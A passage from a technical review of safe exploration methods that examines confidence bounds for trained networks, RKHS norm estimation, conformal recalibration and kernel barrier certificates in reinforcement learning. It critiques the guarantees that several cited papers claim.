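If two networks each have norm at most 1, the distance between them is at most 2. With R = 0.1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a log-determinant of 10, β is 2.4 and the interval extends 4.8σ on each side. The interval for an ordinary Gaussian process with the same kernel k would extend only 1.4σ, because f also has norm at most 1 in the RKHS of k. The proven interval for the trained network is more than three times as wide as the interval for the Gaussian process, which learns no features.

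The trained network may predict much better than the Gaussian process, but the proof doesn't use this improvement. Since σ comes from k, a kernel on the raw inputs, the intervals don't narrow when the network learns that only one of a robot's ten settings matters.

The size of k is also a problem. Oliveira proves that for networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, and bounded inputs and weights, some multiple b² of a Matérn kernel dominates k_G. The proof shows that b is finite but doesn't give its value. At an untried input, σ can grow in proportion to b. For example, if a noise-free measurement at a neighbouring input leaves σ = 0.05 when b = 1, it leaves σ = 50 when b = 1,000.

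An example with M possible networks shows why b may be large. Suppose that each network outputs +1 or −1 at every input, and that k_Θ is 1 for identical weights and 0 otherwise. The feature vector of an input is then the list of its M outputs, so k_G(x, x) = M. With 1,000 networks, σ starts at about 32, even though every network's output is ±1. This is because the RKHS contains all weighted sums of the networks, and the interval has to allow for them. Eliminating the networks that fit the data badly would avoid having to allow for these sums, and the resulting bound would depend on log M, which is about 7.

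For a network with p weights, a Matérn kernel k_Θ also requires the output to have more than p/2 derivatives with respect to the weights. A tanh network has these derivatives, but they can be enormous. With 1,000 weights, the condition involves derivatives beyond the 500th, and the 501st derivative of tanh at zero is about 10¹⁰³⁸. The Matérn kernel's scaling offsets part of this, so this number isn't an estimate of b, but it suggests that a usable b would be hard to obtain. ReLU networks lack these derivatives, so the argument doesn't cover them.

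#### What the paper proves about regret

Oliveira uses the confidence bound to analyse an approximate form of Thompson sampling. In each round, the algorithm trains a network from new random weights and picks the input with the highest prediction. Occasionally the starting network is already close to the true function, and if λ is large enough, training on noisy data doesn't move it far away. The algorithm then picks the best input, and doing so repeatedly reduces σ there.

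The regret theorem assumes a finite set of inputs, realizability and a unique best input. The penalty λ must grow slightly faster than log t, and the random weights must have a sufficient chance of landing near the true ones. The regret then grows like

√T · (log T)^(ζ + q(1 + d/4)),

where q > 1 describes how fast λ grows, ζ limits how far bad starting networks are from the truth, and d is an effective dimension that measures how rarely a good starting network occurs. Under standard conditions, d is at most the number of weights. If d were 1,000, the power of log T would exceed 250, and for a million rounds the logarithmic factor alone would be more than 10²⁸⁰. Oliveira notes that d may be much smaller for particular problems.

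In the experiment, the true function was a small tanh network on a grid of 41 points. Over 300 rounds, most of the ten runs visited the best point repeatedly, but some rarely or never did. Faster growth of λ generally lowered regret, although it makes the theoretical bound worse. The experiment didn't test how often the confidence intervals contained the true function.

The theorem isn't a safety guarantee, because the algorithm picks the input with the highest prediction without checking a lower limit. The confidence bound needs neither a finite set of inputs nor a unique optimum, so it could define a safe set as the inputs where g(x, θ) − 2βσ(x) ≥ h. An engineer would first need a numerical value for b and a reason to believe that some network matches the real system exactly.

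### Estimating the norm from data

The engineer still has to supply B, the upper bound on the norm, with either fresh data or a union bound. Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm, so any upper estimate needs another assumption.

Tokmak and colleagues assume that the norms of the true function and of functions generated by a known random procedure are independent draws from the same distribution. Their algorithm uses this procedure to generate 1,000 functions consistent with the measurements so far, calculates their norms, discards the largest 78 or so, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A recurrent network can raise B further, but the proof does not use the network. Under the assumption, B is at least as large as the true function's norm with probability at least 90%, and this statement holds with 99% confidence.

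Another theorem combines this estimate with the usual confidence bound and covers inputs chosen adaptively. With the paper's settings, it guarantees that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, again with 99% confidence. The kernel stays fixed, so a learned feature map would need a new set of random functions and a new reason to trust the assumption. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to placing a prior on the true function.

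In their test, the estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 functions, but all 200 had norms between 1 and 10. The recipe adds 500 kernel functions with random weights between −1 and 1, which typically gives a norm of about 13 before the data constrain it. The test therefore provides little evidence about functions more complex than those the recipe typically produces.

The confidence interval is also inconsistent, because the printed formula for σ uses a noise variance of R² while the derivation of β uses R. With R = 0.01, this mismatch makes the noise part of β at least ten times too small.

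Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small cubes around the measured inputs. A function often changes most sharply in unsafe regions, so separate norms let the algorithm explore faster where the function is smooth. For example, the system x′ = ax settles when a = 0.9999 but grows without limit when a = 1.0001. However, the guarantee covers one cube at a time, and with three cubes per measurement, the algorithm uses 91 regions after 30 measurements.

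Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, replace the random functions with an assumption about smoothness. They measure the function without noise on finer and finer grids and calculate the squared norm of the interpolating function each time. For Matérn and similar kernels, they prove that the gap between this value and the true squared norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing. One can therefore extrapolate the squared norm to a spacing of zero. If the squared norms are 16, 18 and 19 at spacings of 4, 2 and 1, they equal 20 minus the spacing, so the estimated norm is √20.

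A second version of the method is meant to give an upper bound on the norm. For a sine wave whose true norm was 21.19, it gave 21.29. Wenzel and colleagues write that this version always gave an upper bound where they knew the true norm, but in one of their results it gave 4.49873 for a true value of 4.49880. The difference is negligible, but it shows that the result is an estimate and not a proven bound. They describe the method as partly heuristic for finite data.

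The method suits functions that an engineer can evaluate safely and exactly. One example is a slow-to-compute controller for a chemical reactor. With the controller's norm estimated as 46, an approximation built from 50 values stayed within the error bound at all 10,000 test points. In safe exploration, the unknown function can't be evaluated this freely, because a grid over the whole domain includes unsafe inputs. The two-dimensional tests used 81 points in each direction, and the same grid for a controller with ten settings would have about 10¹⁹ points.

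### Conformal recalibration

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the function or the features. The engineer sets aside n calibration measurements and computes the score |y − μ(x)|/σ(x) for each. The multiplier q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted error rate. If the calibration measurements and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x) contains the next observation with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the network has memorised the noise in its training data.

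The guarantee covers one new measurement. To cover 100 experiments simultaneously with 95% probability, a union bound requires α = 0.0005, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration measurements.

A safe exploration algorithm also breaks exchangeability, because it chooses inputs that differ from the calibration data. The multiplier q scales σ by the same factor everywhere, so it can't correct a network that understates uncertainty only in unexplored regions. Weighted conformal prediction can adjust for a known change in how the inputs are chosen, but not for inputs that could never have appeared in the calibration data.

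Online versions of conformal prediction do not assume exchangeability and adjust the intervals after every observation. In Gibbs and Candès's 2021 method, the intervals widen after a miss and narrow slightly after a success. If the method starts at the target miss rate α ≤ ½ and uses step size η, the fraction of misses in T rounds differs from α by at most (1 − α + η)/(ηT) for any sequence of inputs. With α = η = 0.05 and T = 100, this allows up to 25 misses. The conformal method for Bayesian optimisation described earlier also controls the fraction of unsafe trials. Neither method can guarantee zero errors, because both rely on errors to correct themselves.

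### Keeping the network out of the certificate

A network can also choose actions or make predictions while a model with a fixed kernel determines what is safe. Like the Lipschitz-only algorithm described earlier, this design keeps overconfident features from enlarging the safe set.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network policy and a barrier function together. The barrier is defined as in the earlier certificates, except that it must be at least ν, instead of 1, at unsafe states. If the barrier starts at η and rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν.

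The barrier is a weighted sum of squared exponential kernels on the raw states, so the engineer can calculate its norm exactly. The dynamics are unknown, so the method estimates the barrier's expected value at the next state with a conditional mean embedding, which it learns by kernel regression on past transitions. The theory assumes that the true embedding belongs to a suitable RKHS and adds an error allowance of ε times the barrier's norm. The kernel doesn't depend on the policy network, so training the policy can't change which states the certificate treats as similar.

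The algorithm intervenes only after the system has entered an unsafe state, so violations during training are expected. When it intervenes, it fits a linear model to recent transitions and changes the action as little as possible to return the system to a safe state.

| Environment | State variables | Training steps | Violations in training | Reported safety probability of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
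| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 |

In tests, the final policies incurred no safety costs in five of the seven environments, and on the ant they earned about four times the reward of the best competing method. On the mountain car, however, their safety cost was higher than that of all four competitors.

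The reported probabilities don't follow from the theorem. Majumdar and colleagues give the error bound as ε = √(1/N)(1 + √(2 log(1/ζ))), where N is the number of samples and ζ is the probability that the error exceeds ε. For the hopper, N = 2,000 and ζ = 0.00001, so ε is about 0.13. At a state where the barrier is lowest, its expected value can't fall, so c must be at least about ε times the barrier's norm. The value ν can't exceed that norm. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, cT/ν is therefore at least about 130, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The printed formula for c takes the minimum over all states, but a valid bound needs the maximum. This may explain why the published figures are much better.

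The formula for ε is also too optimistic for exploration. It applies to samples from a single distribution, but the next state's distribution depends on the current state and action. At a state far from all the data, the estimated embedding is close to zero however large N is, so its error can be close to 1. A valid allowance would have to grow with distance from the data, as σ does in a Gaussian process.

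Giving the network a more limited role avoids these difficulties. Tokmak and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning by training network policies in simulation, changing the simulated environment, and then tuning only a constant added to the policy's actions. A Gaussian process with a fixed Matérn kernel modelled how the reward depended on this constant, which had between one and eight components. Their algorithm improved the reward in all six environments without a violation, while SafeOpt with too small a norm bound often tried unsafe values. The guarantee still depends on the assumption behind their norm estimate, but the kernel only has to describe a function of at most eight numbers, and the network's weights no longer change.
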